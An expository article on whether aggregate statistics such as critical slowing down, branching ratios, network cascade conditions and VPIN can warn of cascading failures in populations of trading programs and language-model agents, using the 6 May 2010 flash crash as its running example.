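# Leading indicators of cascading failure in populations of interacting AI agents

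## What a leading indicator is, and the flash crash of 6 May 2010

A leading indicator is a statistic that changes before a failure, early enough for someone to act. A population of agents is a group of many automated decision-makers that affect one another through messages, prices or shared resources. Trading programs already form such populations, and companies are starting to deploy groups of language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the actions, often with memory and tools. These populations can suffer a cascade, a failure that grows because each agent's response triggers responses in others. Can a leading indicator be found in data from the whole population when no single agent's record would show the collective failure coming?

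People have tested that idea longest in financial markets, and most of the debate goes back to the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. This became known as the flash crash, a name now used for any very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The 2010 crash is a good running example because automated programs did much of the trading and the exchange recorded every trade by account.

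### The course of the crash

All times here are Eastern Time. The futures exchange and some later papers use Chicago time, which is one hour earlier, so 2:45 p.m. appears in those papers as 13:45.

The staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records. The quotation mislabels its first time as Chicago time when it is Eastern. The two accounts are not independent, because the regulators based part of theirs on an early version of the paper.

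The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, then worth a little over $50,000. Volatility was already unusually high that afternoon, and liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, was falling. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

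On the three preceding days, about 5,900 E-minis changed hands in an average minute. At that pace the algorithm would have sold some 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes. If it kept to its target, the whole market was trading something like 29,000 contracts a minute. Heavier trading by anyone made the algorithm sell faster, even when traders were only reselling to each other what they had just bought. The regulators called this reselling "hot potato" volume.

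At first, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and investors who wanted to hold the contracts absorbed the sales. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling shares or index funds, which carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market. Buyers then ran short, and by 2:45:28 the E-mini's order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said that in the last moment of the decline, sales of 1,100 contracts by several participants took the price down 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second.

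That set off the exchange's circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity once some quantity crosses a limit. This one is meant to prevent chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level. It paused trading for five seconds. The market reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes, and by 3:08 the E-mini was close to where it had been before the drop.

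The disruption to individual shares lasted longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the Dow Jones index was almost 9 per cent below its opening level at its lowest point. The index fell 900 points of that in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen.

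### What the fastest traders did

High-frequency traders were early suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed an account as an intermediary if, over 3 to 5 May, it regularly both bought and sold, kept its net position close to zero during each day and ended the day with almost no net position. They labelled the sixteen most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the other 190 or so "Market Makers".

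The sixteen High Frequency Trader accounts did about 34 per cent of all trading on the earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May. Yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500, while someone was trying to sell 75,000. During the fall, accounts building up short positions for the day outsold those building up long ones by 33,944 contracts, several times what all the intermediaries together were willing to hold. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold.

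To test whether traders behaved differently during the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues compared, second by second, the change in each group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the previous twenty. They then checked whether this relationship shifted while prices were falling. They found a shift for the Market Makers but almost none for the High Frequency Traders. These were the busiest accounts in the market, and they went into the crash trading much as they had all week.

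This is the most important finding for anyone who hopes to detect a collective failure by inspecting the participants, but it has three weaknesses. The test pools the sixteen accounts, so it could miss odd behaviour by one of them. It is also imprecise. On ordinary days the group bought a net total of about 31 contracts when the price rose one tick, and the margin of error during the fall is wide enough to hide a change of nearly half that amount. Finally, the data contain only completed trades, so they would not show a trader cancelling all its bids and leaving the market, although disappearing bids were a large part of what went wrong.

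The seller's record did stand out, because no trader had changed its net position by so much in a day since the start of the year. But whether its large order would break the market depended on how much the other traders could absorb, which the seller's record could not have shown.

### Causes still in dispute

Nanex, a market-data company, disputed that the sell order was to blame. It pointed instead to a flood of price quotes and delays in the data feeds, which it believed set off a feedback loop. As Golub and colleagues summarise its case, the algorithm did not push the price down because it waited for buyers to come to it, and it made most of its sales after the market had turned. The official figures are consistent with that timing, since some 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the pause. But there is evidence against the claim that the algorithm waited for buyers. Albert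 Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once at whatever price is available.

The US government later blamed the trader Navinder Sarao for "spoofing", or placing orders he meant to cancel to give a false picture of supply. Fortune (2016) reported on a millisecond-by-millisecond study of the day's trading, co-authored by the former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, which found it highly unlikely that those orders could have caused the crash.

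Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They argue that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, so the large seller had to rely on whatever buyers were present at one venue. According to an article about this research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices for the same stock stopped lining up across venues just before the crash, and the stocks in which this happened first were also the first to fall. This is the kind of pattern a leading indicator should show, but researchers found it afterwards in data from a single day, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence suggestive.

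The best indicator to watch depends on which account of the crash is right. If the official account is right, it is selling pressure relative to buyers' capacity. On Nanex's account, it would be delays in the data, and on Menkveld and Yueshen's, price gaps between venues. An indicator can work without anyone understanding why, as barometers did for a long time, but with only one crash as evidence, it is hard to tell a working indicator from a coincidence.

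### The vocabulary of prediction

An *aggregate statistic* is a number computed over the whole population. One example is total E-mini volume, which was about 5.1 million contracts on 6 May, against a daily average of 2.4 million over the previous three days. Not everyone can compute every aggregate statistic. On 6 May, the public could see prices, volumes and the ten nearest price levels of the order book, but not who was trading, so other traders could not compute the intermediaries' combined holdings.

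A *leading* indicator changes before the failure, while a *coincident* indicator changes during it. The thinning liquidity before 2:32 p.m. may have been a leading indicator. The nearly empty order book at 2:45:28 was a coincident one, because the price had already collapsed by then.

*Lead time* is the interval between the warning and the failure. An alarm at 2:32 would have come a little over 13 minutes before the pause. How much lead time is enough depends on who has to respond: the exchange's circuit breaker had almost none and needed almost none, since no human had to decide anything. (The E-mini's recovery after the pause is consistent with the pause having helped, though it does not prove it.)

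Researchers must define failure before they can count an indicator's hits and misses. Golub and colleagues studied "mini flash crashes" in single stocks, which they define as at least ten price moves in one direction within 1.5 seconds, adding up to more than 0.8 per cent. They found 5,140 such crashes, up and down, in the four volatile months they examined, with an average length of about 0.4 seconds. This definition gives researchers thousands of cases to learn from but hardly any time to act on a warning. Events on the scale of 6 May allow more time to act, but there are very few of them to learn from.

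The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without a failure in which the indicator gives a warning. Suppose an alarm had sounded on 4 and 6 May but not on 3 or 5 May. It would have warned of the crash, but it would also have sounded on one of the three days without a crash, a false positive rate of one in three. Even a much lower rate can be a problem, because crashes are so rare that most alarms may be false.

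That rate depends on the threshold for an alarm. The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that the indicator gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failing case than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, the score could be the gap between the day's highest and lowest E-mini price. This was 9.8 per cent on 6 May and averaged 1.5 per cent over the three days before, so 6 May scores higher than each of those days and the AUC for this small sample is 1. But the score is useless as a forecast, because the crash itself caused the wide gap. A high AUC is not evidence of lead time unless the score uses only information from before the failure.

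Finally, a *benchmark predictor* is a simple, already available indicator that a new one must beat to be worth using. On 6 May the obvious benchmark is realised volatility, the size of recent price swings, which was unusually high before the big sell order began. VPIN is a measure of one-sided trading that its inventors say had reached abnormal levels hours before the crash. That rise is useful only if it gives traders information they couldn't get from recent price swings.

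### Three routes to collective failure

Trading programs interact mainly through prices. Language-model agents can also read each other's messages and build on each other's work, which gives them more ways to fail together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe. It describes six ways for a group of agents inside one organisation to fail. Three concern how agents come to share a fault, and the others are garbled communication, wrong assumptions about other agents, and conflicting goals. The paper is a guide for risk managers and doesn't count incidents, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. The examples below are invented.

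Agents can copy one another, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. Suppose three agents review the same supplier invoice, and each can see the earlier verdicts. The first approves it by mistake. The second might have objected on its own but goes along, and the third sees two approvals and does the same. This is dangerous because the invoice then appears to have passed three independent checks.

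They can also pass on errors. An agent in the personnel department wrongly enters a new employee as a senior manager. The IT agent then grants access to confidential files, and the finance agent sets up the wrong salary. Both of these agents have done their jobs correctly on a bad input, without copying anyone's judgement.

Agents can also react alike to one shock. Suppose a company runs two hundred customer-service agents on the same underlying model, and a software update changes the format of the order records. All two hundred misread the new format and begin to issue refunds that nobody is owed, even if they have never exchanged a message. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Strictly speaking, it is not a cascade, because no agent's response triggered another's, but it could easily start one if the refunds emptied an account that other agents draw on.

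The flash crash mixed these routes. Stop orders in individual shares reacted alike to falling prices, but each forced sale also pushed the price towards the level that would trigger the next order. Arbitrageurs passed the pressure from one market to another, which required no error. It is much harder to establish from trading records whether traders copied each other or only read the same prices at the same time. The number of accounts selling in a given second would rise in both cases.

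## Why a population of agents might show warning signs, and when it cannot

On 6 May 2010, the fastest accounts in the E-mini futures market traded much as they had all week, yet the market collapsed. A statistic can warn of such an event only if something about the population changes beforehand while its members behave as usual. The best-studied change of this kind is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain tipping points. A tipping point is a level of stress or adoption beyond which a population moves by itself to a different state.

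### The mathematics of slow recovery

Take any aggregate statistic with a normal level, such as the number of requests waiting for a company's agents, and let x be its distance from that level. The simplest model of how x changes is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

The first term pulls x back towards zero, and the recovery rate λ sets the strength of the pull. The second term adds noise, where dW is a stream of small, independent random shocks and σ sets their size. Without noise, a disturbance shrinks to exp(−λt) of its initial size after time t, so about 37 per cent remains at t = 1/λ.

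The variance of x is the average of x². The pull reduces it at a rate of 2λ times its current value, while the noise increases it at a constant rate of σ². These effects cancel when the variance equals σ²/(2λ).

Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself one time step earlier. Over a step of length Δt, the next value of x is exp(−λΔt) times the current value plus independent noise, so the autocorrelation is exp(−λΔt).

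With σ = 1 and Δt = 1, the numbers are:

| Recovery rate λ | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

A fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can see both changes without deliberately disturbing the system, because everyday noise already disturbs it.

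In a small extension of the model, a warning sign can appear in the population's average without being noticeable in any single agent. Suppose there are 1,000 agents. Each pulls itself back to normal at a rate of 1, but the others also push it with a strength of c times the population's average deviation. The average therefore recovers at a rate of 1 − c. If c rises from 0 to 0.9, perhaps because the agents have begun to read each other's output, the average's recovery rate, λ, falls from 1 to 0.1, and its variance rises tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005. (Both variances are small because the noise of 1,000 agents mostly cancels out.) The variance of any single agent rises only from 0.500 to about 0.505, so an auditor reading that agent's log would see nothing unusual.

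This shows that the idea is coherent, but it is close to the best case for aggregate statistics, since every agent responds equally to every other and their noise is independent.

### How generic the signs are

Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in a 2009 review that lakes, climates, financial markets and epileptic brains could all show the same warning signs before a sudden shift: slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance. Dakos (2011) reprints the review as a chapter in *Expecting the Unexpected*.

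Close to a resting point, almost any smooth system behaves like the equation above, whatever it is made of. A common picture is a ball in a valley. Stress makes the valley shallower, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each nudge, until the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. Mathematicians call the valley's disappearance a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. In any continuous model that approaches a fold, λ provably reaches zero there.

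How early warning signs appear depends on the type of tipping point. According to *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026), variance near a fold grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point, so it doubles only once three quarters of that distance has gone. Near three other common types, variance grows as one over the distance itself, so it doubles at the halfway mark. The amount of warning could therefore differ considerably between two populations under the same stress.

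The bigger difficulty is that slowing doesn't imply an approaching fold, even though an approaching fold produces slowing. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) showed that the same signs also precede non-catastrophic changes. A population of agents might slow down before a mild, reversible change in how it divides its work. Boettiger and Hastings, in *From patterns to predictions*, warned that truly generic signals are unlikely to exist and urged researchers to study transitions in particular real systems instead.

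Variance has a further weakness, because it depends on σ as well as λ. Doubling the size of the noise quadruples variance even if stability doesn't change. Masuda gives the example of a process with slowly growing noise and no tipping point. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of a trend, equals 1 for an unbroken rise, and it can be close to 1 for this process. Masuda therefore tests whether variance accelerates, as it should near a tipping point, or only rises linearly. In one simulated system this test detected the approaching fold in all 100 runs, but its estimates of where the fold lay varied considerably. The test also requires measurements at known levels of stress, so before applying it to a population of agents, someone would have to work out what the stress is.

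Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, proposed a stricter rule as a correction to Scheffer and his colleagues. Variance and autocorrelation must both rise, and a rise in only one proves nothing. They reasoned that the variance divided by the recovery time 1/λ always equals σ²/2, so variance and autocorrelation should move together.

The rule holds only while σ stays constant. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 while σ falls from 1 to 0.3, variance drops from 0.5 to 0.45 as the system approaches its tipping point, and anyone following the rule would dismiss a true warning. *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise* (Morr, Riechers and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in simulations of a fold. Autocorrelation still rose in those simulations, because σ doesn't appear in its formula. Autocorrelation is therefore the safer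 of the two signs when noise levels drift, provided that successive shocks are independent. Noise in a population of agents is likely to drift, because the flow of work varies with the hour and the day of the week.

### Counting what each event triggers

Recovery rates describe small fluctuations around a normal level. A cascade is easier to describe by counting events, such as forced sales or mistaken approvals. The *branching ratio*, n, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

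If the branching ratio n is 0.9, one event triggers 0.9 others on average, those trigger 0.81, and so on. The average total, including the original event, is 1 + n + n² + …, which equals 1/(1 − n) when n is below 1. Branching ratios of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 give average totals of 2, 10 and 100 events. When n is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until it runs out of agents to affect or something stops it.

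Because this curve is steep near 1, a small error in estimating n there causes a large error in the expected size of a cascade. Someone who estimates n at 0.50 when it is really 0.55 will expect cascades to average 2 events, when the true average is 2.2. Someone who estimates 0.94 when n is really 0.99 will expect about 17 events, when the true average is 100. Individual cascades also vary widely around these averages. If the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, then even at n = 0.9 about 41 per cent of events trigger nothing, so a few harmless incidents are weak evidence that a population is safe.

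In the model of 1,000 agents, the branching ratio n equals c, because a unit of deviation in one agent produces c units in the population, which produce c² more. The recovery rate of the average is 1 − n, so measuring slow recovery and measuring self-excitation are both ways to estimate n. The relation is less exact in real populations, and estimates of n from market data are themselves disputed.

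### When one agent can set off the rest

So far every agent has influenced every other. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies agents with only a few random links each. Each agent has a threshold φ and switches from "off" to "on" once at least that fraction of its neighbours are on. An agent is vulnerable if one switched neighbour is enough to switch it, which happens when it has at most 1/φ links.

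A tiny seed can start a cascade across a large network only if the vulnerable agents connect to one another widely enough. Watts's condition for this is

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of agents with k links, ρₖ is the share of those agents that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of links per agent. Dividing both sides by z makes the condition easier to interpret. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k links with probability k pₖ/z, and if that agent is vulnerable, it can pass the change along its k − 1 other links. The left side divided by z is therefore a branching ratio for the network, which must exceed 1 to meet the condition.

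Suppose the links form at random and every agent switches once a fifth of its neighbours have switched. Agents with up to five links are then vulnerable. With an average of one link per agent, the branching ratio is 0.98, slightly too low for a large cascade. It is 1.9 with three links, 1.3 with five and only 0.1 with ten. A tiny seed can set off a large cascade when the average is between about 1 and 5.8 links per agent. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* explains that below the lower limit the network breaks into disconnected pieces, and above the upper limit most agents have so many unswitched neighbours that a single switched one cannot sway them.

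So adding connections can make a population safer, but only if very few agents switch at first. If a faulty update switches a fifth of the agents at once, an agent with ten links has two switched neighbours on average, which is enough to switch it too.

Watts also found that cascades near the upper limit are especially hard to anticipate. Most seeds there have almost no effect because they miss the one connected cluster of vulnerable agents, but a seed that reaches it can cause nearly the whole network to fail. The record before such a failure would be a long series of incidents that stayed small.

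### Failures without warning

All these signs depend on λ falling, or n rising, for some time before the failure. That doesn't always happen.

The clearest exception is a sudden outside shock, which can push a population out of a stable state even if that state hasn't weakened beforehand. The two hundred customer-service agents that misread a new record format failed this way, since no statistic of their earlier behaviour could have revealed that the format was about to change.

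Random noise can do the same without any outside event, if enough small shocks happen to fall in the same direction. Ecologists have disputed whether such jumps give any warning. John Drake suggested that they might, because variance and autocorrelation tend to rise in records that end in a chance jump. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) tested this in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* by simulating thousands of series from two models, one with two stable states and one with only one. They kept only the series that happened to move far from normal and looked at the data just before the move. The indicators tended to rise in both models, but the second had no other stable state to tip into, so the rise there could not have been a sign of tipping.

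Large chance excursions are rare but quick. The waiting time for one grows as exp(L²/σ²), where L is its size, while the excursion lasts only about log(L/σ). Going from L = 2σ to L = 3σ makes the wait roughly 150 times longer but the excursion only about 1.6 times longer. During the excursion, successive values all move the same way, which raises autocorrelation and variance. The rise is real, but it happens once the failure is already under way, so it leaves very little lead time. Anyone who searches records of past crashes for rising indicators will therefore tend to find some.

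Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined a Greenland ice core that records abrupt warmings during the last ice age, and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before them. They concluded that noise caused these jumps and that early detection of future ones "might be wishful thinking". Their evidence is suggestive, but their claim to exclude a bifurcation is too strong, because their own simulations show that a rise in autocorrelation is hard to detect even when present, and their test assumes noise of constant strength.

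Stress can also build up too fast for the usual warning signs to work. The formulas for variance and autocorrelation assume that the system stays close to its resting point while conditions change slowly. *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition using ε, the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which the stress changes. The signs work only when ε is small. If a backlog normally clears in ten minutes and demand doubles within five, ε is 2, and the failure may happen before anyone has collected enough data to notice slower recovery.

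Clarke and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing many places at one moment instead of following one place over time. In a population of agents, this would mean computing the variance across agents. Their model is a ring of points that each pull their neighbours towards their own value. The method works there even under fast stress, as long as this coupling is weak. Strong coupling makes all the points move together, which removes the differences the method relies on. It also makes cascades among agents more likely, so the method may fail in the populations most at risk.

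Finally, a system might jump to a new state without slowing beforehand. *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) claims that this is the normal case for a very broad class of "intelligent systems", including AI models trained on their own output. The paper's model tracks the shares of N competing options. In every round it raises each share to the power α, rescales the shares to add up to 1, and replaces a fraction β of the total with an even spread. A high α makes popular options more popular. Once α exceeds 1/(1 − β), an even spread becomes unstable and most of the weight suddenly falls on one option. According to the paper, variance and autocorrelation stay finite up to that point and so give no warning.

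The paper's own first theorem contradicts this. It shows that each round multiplies a small departure from the even spread by (1 − β)α. When β = 0.1, this factor is 0.45 at α = 0.5, 0.90 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 1.1, and it reaches 1 at the threshold, α ≈ 1.11. Departures therefore fade more slowly as α rises toward the threshold, which is textbook critical slowing down. If a little noise disturbs the shares, the factor is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of their departures.

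The error seems to come from treating a sudden jump and a gradual slowing of recovery as alternatives. The paper even lists the fold among continuous transitions, although a fold is the standard example of a jump preceded by slowing. Its simulations don't settle the question, because they measure how diverse the options remain and how long collapse takes above the threshold, rather than how fast the system recovers below it. The narrower claim that entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, is a poor statistic to monitor still holds. Near an even spread across options, entropy changes only with the square of a small departure from that spread, so someone watching average entropy could miss a slowdown that is clear in each option's share.

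Some systems jump to a new state without first recovering more slowly from disturbances. The proof that this slowing precedes a fold covers continuous models, but software has many hard limits. A group of agents that pays suppliers from a shared account may behave exactly the same with $10,000 left as with $1,000 left, until a payment bounces. The useful indicator in this case would be the account balance, since recovery rates would give no warning.

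### Watching only part of the population

Most monitors will observe only some of the agents, which makes the choice of statistic matter even more. In *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators. Each oscillator runs at its own pace but is pulled towards its neighbours, and many synchronize when the pull is strong enough. They gradually strengthened the pull and tried to detect signs of synchronization before it happened.

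With every oscillator observed, all three statistics gave a warning in every run. With only three to five observed, the variance over time of the group's agreement, a natural choice for an aggregate statistic, gave a warning in at most 5 per cent of runs. The average level of agreement gave a warning in 38 per cent of runs when the oscillators were chosen at random. The best statistic was the size of each oscillator's own fluctuations around its steady rotation, which gave a warning in 82 per cent of runs with randomly chosen oscillators and 100 per cent with the most informative ones. Individual records can therefore carry a warning, although in the model of 1,000 agents each agent's own noise hid it.

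Kato and Masuda had to observe the whole network once, at 90 per cent of the critical strength, to find the most informative oscillators. A real monitor could not count on being able to do this. Every simulation also ended in a transition, so the study does not show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

Even an observer who can see everything has to reduce thousands of measurements to a few. A common method is to track the combination of variables that fluctuates most. Morr and colleagues show how this can fail in a model of ocean plankton, where the method picks out the predators, whose numbers fluctuate most, while the loss of stability occurs among their prey. In a market, the method could similarly pick out total volume because it swings widely, and miss that price gaps between venues are closing more slowly.

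### Three requirements for a useful warning

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) condenses these problems into three requirements. They were written for ecologists but apply equally well to agents.

The failure must be of a kind that produces warning signs. Proverbio and colleagues call this condition dynamical plausibility, and judging it requires some knowledge of the mechanism before computing any statistic. Agents could plausibly show slowing if they increasingly copy one another, but not if the failure comes from a hidden software fault they share.

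The signs must also be measurable with the data available. The standard error of a lag-1 autocorrelation ρ estimated from m observations is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/m). With a hundred observations, the error is about 0.09 when ρ is 0.37. That is small enough to detect a rise to 0.90, but not a fall in λ from 1 to 0.8, which raises the autocorrelation only to 0.45. In simulations of a bee colony under slowly rising stress, Proverbio and colleagues needed about 1,600 days of data at each stress level before the trend became statistically significant. With a year of data, they found no lasting signal. Agents that act every second produce observations far faster than bees, but a thousand readings taken within one recovery time contain little more information than a handful.

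Finally, the signs must distinguish populations that go on to fail from those that stay healthy. Standard indicators failed to do this in the same team's records from real hives. It is especially hard when failures are rare. Suppose a population of agents fails in one hour out of every thousand, and an indicator catches 90 per cent of failures with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Over a thousand hours, it would raise an average of about 50 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. An operator might accept that many false alarms if each one triggered a five-second pause, but not if each one shut the system down for the day.

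## VPIN: how the best-known flash-crash predictor is computed and what was claimed for it

VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, is based on a theory of how financial markets break, not on critical slowing down. David Easley and Maureen O'Hara, economists at Cornell University, invented it with Marcos López de Prado, then head of high-frequency futures trading at the hedge fund Tudor Investment Corporation. They argue that a market becomes fragile when the traders who normally absorb everyone else's orders keep losing money, and that a fairly simple statistic, computed from prices and volumes, can show this hours before a crash.

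### Toxic order flow

Market makers offer to buy slightly below the current price and to sell slightly above it. Suppose one offers to buy at $99 and sell at $101. If buyers and sellers turn up at random, the market maker earns $2 on each pair of trades. But a seller who knows that the price is about to fall to $90 can choose that moment to accept the $99 offer, and the market maker then loses $9.

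Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, call order flow "toxic" when market makers, perhaps without realising it, lose money to better-informed traders. They count knowledge of other people's need to trade as information. The fund that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts on 6 May 2010 was therefore informed, even if it had no special insight into the economy, because it knew that a lot of selling was coming.

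Informed traders all want to trade in the same direction, so toxic flow is one-sided. Market makers who keep buying from such traders build up a position that loses value, and eventually some of them stop trading. The management magazine strategy+business describes how this can set off a cascade, in which each withdrawal leads other market makers to withdraw. *Advances in High Frequency Strategies* (López de Prado, 2012) argues that such crashes should be predictable because the stress on market makers builds gradually, sometimes over hours.

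The records of 6 May only partly support this account, because the fastest traders hardly changed their behaviour as prices fell. Easley and his co-authors also acknowledge that no existing model describes many competing market makers who can enter and leave markets within microseconds. The argument that toxic flow can lead to a crash is therefore plausible, but nobody has derived it mathematically.

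### The model behind VPIN

VPIN descends from PIN, the probability of informed trading, which Easley, O'Hara and others developed in the 1990s. Their model divides trading into periods. In each period there is news with probability α. If there is news, informed traders send μ orders on average, all of them buys if the news is good and all of them sells if it is bad. Uninformed traders send an average of ε buy orders and ε sell orders in every period, whether or not there is news. An average period therefore has αμ + 2ε orders, of which αμ come from informed traders, and

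PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

If news arrives in 40 per cent of periods (α = 0.4), with μ = 100 and ε = 80, then PIN is 40/200, or 0.2. When good and bad news are equally likely, a market maker breaks even with an opening spread of PIN times the gap between the asset's good-news and bad-news values. If that gap is $2, the spread is 40 cents. If the number of informed orders then doubles, PIN rises to 0.33 and the break-even spread to 67 cents. A market maker who doesn't notice the change and keeps the spread at 40 cents will lose money.

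The market in this model can also freeze. If the uninformed traders leave, ε falls to zero, PIN reaches 1 and the spread widens to the full $2. Informed traders can no longer profit at those prices, so trading stops.

Nobody can observe α, μ and ε directly. Researchers traditionally estimated them by fitting the model to daily counts of buys and sells, which is difficult in very active markets. VPIN avoids this fitting by relying on the imbalance that informed traders cause. The average absolute gap between buys and sells is roughly αμ, and the average total is αμ + 2ε, so dividing the gap by the total gives an estimate of PIN.

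This shortcut is slightly biased, because uninformed buys and sells rarely cancel exactly. In the example, chance alone leaves an average gap of about 10 orders in a period without news, which raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.23. Easley and colleagues report simulations in which the error is at most a few thousandths, but the simulations set buys exactly equal to sells in every period without news, so they cannot detect this bias. For 40,000 contracts traded independently, chance would add only about 0.004, but real orders come in batches, so the true figure is probably higher.

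### The algorithm

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, set out the calculation in detail for the E-mini, as part of a replication that failed to confirm some of the inventors' main claims. It has four steps:

1. Put all trades in order and cut them into buckets of equal volume V. Andersen and Bondarenko use 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. If a trade is too large for the current bucket, the excess goes into the next one.
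2. Divide the volume in each bucket into buys, V_B, and sells, V_S.
3. Compute the bucket's imbalance, |V_B − V_S| / V.
4. Average the imbalances of the last 50 buckets. Each time a new bucket fills up, drop the oldest and compute the average again.

A bucket with 26,000 buys and 14,000 sells has an imbalance of 12,000/40,000, or 0.30. If half of the last 50 buckets have an imbalance of 0.30 and the other half 0.10, VPIN is 0.20.

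Step 3 discards the direction of each imbalance. A bucket with an imbalance of 0.30 towards buying followed by one of 0.30 towards selling gives the same average as two buckets of 0.30 towards selling, although only the two selling buckets leave market makers with a growing position. VPIN therefore cannot predict whether prices will rise or fall, and its inventors don't claim that it can.

VPIN is called "volume-synchronized" because it updates each time a bucket fills. Its inventors treat volume as a rough measure of how fast news is reaching the market, so they want more readings when trading is busy. At the average pace of the three days before the crash, a bucket of 40,000 contracts took about seven minutes to fill. On 6 May, VPIN had 137 readings instead of the usual 50 or so. The average covered almost a full day of trading at 9:30 a.m. but only half a day by 12:17 p.m.

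Measuring time by volume also makes price changes less erratic. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is 3 for a normal distribution. For E-mini price changes sampled about 50 times a day, it was 34 at equal intervals of time and 21 at equal intervals of volume.

The long average makes VPIN slow to react. If the imbalance suddenly rose from 0.20 to 0.60 and stayed there, VPIN would need 25 new buckets to reach 0.40. That would take almost three hours at the ordinary pace. At the pace implied by the large seller's algorithm on 6 May, it would take about 35 minutes, far longer than the crash. VPIN is therefore suited to detecting pressure that has been building for some time.

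### Telling buys from sells

A trade counts as a "buy" here if the buyer accepted an offer that was already posted. Public data often don't show which side accepted the other's offer, so anyone who computes VPIN has to infer it.

The inventors' early papers applied a version of the *tick rule* to one-minute blocks of trading called bars. If a minute's last price is higher than the previous minute's, the rule counts all of that minute's volume as buys. If it is lower, all the volume counts as sells. If the price hasn't changed, the minute gets the same label as the previous one.

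In the 2012 paper they switched to *bulk volume classification*, which divides each minute's volume into buys and sells according to the price change. The buy share is Z(ΔP/σ), where ΔP is the change in price, σ is the standard deviation of such changes, and Z is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

| Price change over the minute | Buy share, tick rule | Buy share, bulk classification | Imbalance, bulk classification |
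|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 2σ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Rise of 1σ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Rise of 0.25σ | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| None | Same as the previous minute | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fall of 1σ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

The two methods can give very different results for the same trades. Suppose a bucket covers two minutes, each with 20,000 contracts, and the price rises by 1σ in the first minute and falls by 0.25σ in the second. The tick rule gives 20,000 buys and 20,000 sells, an imbalance of zero. Bulk classification gives about 24,900 buys and 15,100 sells, an imbalance of 0.24.

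Easley and colleagues label whole minutes even though the exchange publishes every trade. They argue that large traders split their orders into many small ones, and that quotes change too often for anyone to match them reliably with trades. On an average day in May 2010, new and cancelled orders changed the E-mini's quotes about 2.65 million times. The researchers call classifying each trade correctly "a hopeless exercise in any case" and aim only to get the overall imbalance roughly right.

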